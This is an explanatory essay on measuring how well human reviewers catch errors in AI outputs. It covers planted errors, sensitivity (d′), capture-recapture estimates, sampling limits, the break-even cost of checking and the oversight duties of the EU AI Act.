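Good planted errors are hard to write. Litvak's first 100 were so basic that AI systems found them easily, and making them harder meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to test planted flaws before using them. A person sees the original and altered designs of an experiment side by side, without knowing which is which, and chooses the sounder one. The person then learns the flaw and judges whether it is fair and consequential. If specialists can't tell which design is worse even after someone points out the difference, reviewers shouldn't lose marks for missing the flaw.

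A catch rate for planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are similar. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in copies of published AI papers to measure how many its automatic checker would find. The rate doesn't cover any mistakes the papers already contained, which might have been subtler, since their authors and referees had missed them. A hospital could reduce this problem by basing its planted errors on mistakes that patients or colleagues later reported.

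### Settling disagreements

When reviewers disagree, the evidence they recorded often shows how to resolve the disagreement. If they relied on different passages, reading both may settle it. If they relied on the same passage, the criterion is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting.

For cases that remain disputed, *Beyond AI advice* studies a simple rule in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person decides only when they disagree. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, the final verdict is right with probability

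*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the rule is right about 88% of the time, and the second person reviews about a third of the cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the rule is right only 92% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Real accuracy would probably be lower, because disputed cases tend to be the hard ones.

If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, so the second person never sees the case. With the first set of numbers, this happens in nearly 4 cases out of 100, and more often if the two tend to get the same cases wrong. An organisation should therefore also send the second person a random sample of the cases where the first person and the AI agreed.

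### Separating ability from suspicion

With results from planted errors and correct outputs, an organisation can calculate a catch rate and a false-alarm rate. A reviewer can raise both by becoming more suspicious, without getting any better at telling right from wrong. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures the ability separately:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 50% it is 0, and for 10% it is −1.28. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs has a *d*′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 33% of correct outputs has the same *d*′, which means the two are equally able to tell good outputs from bad. But if 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the first reviewer judges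 880 correctly and the second only about 677.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance often miss shifts in suspicion because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, but not how much evidence people demand before deciding. It found that this threshold stayed close to its level without AI when the AI helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

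The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because *z* becomes infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. With this correction, a reviewer with a 10% false-alarm rate has a *d*′ of about 3.2 after catching all of 20 planted errors and about 4.1 after catching all of 200. A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence of how good a reviewer is.

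### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, without anyone planting errors on purpose. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a report and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first had found. If that reviewer found half of *all* the errors, there are about 30 in total:

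20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, including 10 of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer found half of the first's errors, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so they probably missed about five. The same method can be applied to the two researchers who checked dictated medical notes, each of whom missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. If their misses were unrelated, about 0.22 × 0.22, or 5%, of the errors were missed by both.

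But the two reviewers' misses are rarely unrelated, which makes the estimate too low. If the report contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer can notice, the calculation still gives 30, although the true total is 50. The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find. Suppose a report contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 22 errors, both will find about 17 of the same ones, and the estimate will be 29 instead of 60.

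The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on statistics and the other on citations, for example, because they will then find few of the same errors. It also rises if they report things that aren't errors, so someone should confirm each reported error before doing the calculation.

### What a sample of outputs can show

An organisation that can't review everything can check a random sample. The same limits apply as for a model's track record, so 300 outputs without a detected error suggest an error rate below about 1%, or 2% if reviewers catch only half of the errors. If the check is reliable, finding one error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%.

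When reviewers also raise false alarms, the share of outputs they flag has to be corrected. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the estimated error rate is

(share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If a reviewer catches 50% of errors, has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and flags 12% of outputs, the error rate is probably (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 5%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 11%, the estimate falls to 2.6%. When errors are rare, an organisation needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which requires many outputs that it knows to be correct.

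The sample also has to be random. Outputs that a customer complained about, or that an AI marked as uncertain, will contain too many errors of some kinds and too few of others.

### When checking is worth the time

Below some error rate, a careful check costs more than the errors it prevents. Lijo calculates this rate from three quantities, all in minutes. Let *t* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *D* the time it costs someone if it gets through. The break-even error rate is

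*t* / (*D* − *R*)

If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking has about a *q*/*t* chance of finding one, and finding one saves *D* − *R* minutes. That minute is worthwhile if *q*(*D* − *R*)/*t* is more than 1. With *t* = 5, *R* = 10 and *D* = 600, checking breaks even when about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

Above that rate, a reviewer should continue until the chance that the draft contains an error they haven't found has dropped to 0.85%. Lijo's formulas then give these results:

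| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves because they sensibly spend less time looking. People who use the outputs are no worse off, but they don't benefit from the better AI until reviewers stop checking altogether.

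All of this depends on knowing the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes 1% do. The reviewer will save about 12 minutes per draft, but ten times as many errors will get through, and Lijo calculates a total loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so it is better to trust an AI too little than too much. Reviewers have a reason to check less than they should, because the person who saves the time is often not the one who is harmed by the error.

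Before an organisation stops checking, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. If the break-even rate is 0.85%, that takes about 350 audited drafts of the same kind in which auditors find no errors, or about 700 if they catch only half of the errors.

Lijo tested parts of this model on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer's instructions said that looking up a figure took 3 minutes and that a missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every figure or none, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Checking all nine figures also caught every error, so the rate of missed errors did not stay constant. The reviewer only had to do the arithmetic because its instructions stated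 these times, which people seldom know.

Comparing the time saved with the time needed to fix errors can still be useful for judging human work. Lijo applies a related calculation to an experiment with management consultants, whose task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. On average, each saved 11.5 minutes and produced 0.245 more wrong answers, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or didn't think the task was important enough to check.

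### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The duty can apply to education, for example when an AI helps grade students.

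These rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and it is unclear whether any of them will require this measurement. The EU's aviation rules go further, requiring airports that use planted images to record how each screener responds to them.

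Without a measurement, a company could appear to comply by assigning an overseer who approves everything. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a person who routinely approves every output "supplies no oversight at all". They followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their corrections made any difference. Changes to the software made the task more interesting but did not remove that doubt. With regular results from planted errors, the tutors would at least have known how many mistakes they were catching.

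Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight as how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the share of errors that reviewers catch measures only part of effectiveness.

### Where nobody knows the answer

All of these measurements need someone to know the right answer for at least some outputs. Sometimes the answer comes later, as with a forecast, and an organisation can then score its reviewers' verdicts. A proof assistant can give certainty about a formal statement. On many other questions, specialists disagree and no test will settle the matter soon.

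One of Lavinda's classroom exercises asks students to check what a chatbot tells them about carrageenan, a food additive whose safety is contested. The students can find out whether each cited paper exists, what kind of study it was and whether it supports the chatbot's claim. Their instructor can mark these answers, and could plant a false citation to see who notices. But the instructor has no reference answer on carrageenan's safety, so nobody can calculate how often the students are right about it, even if they all agree.
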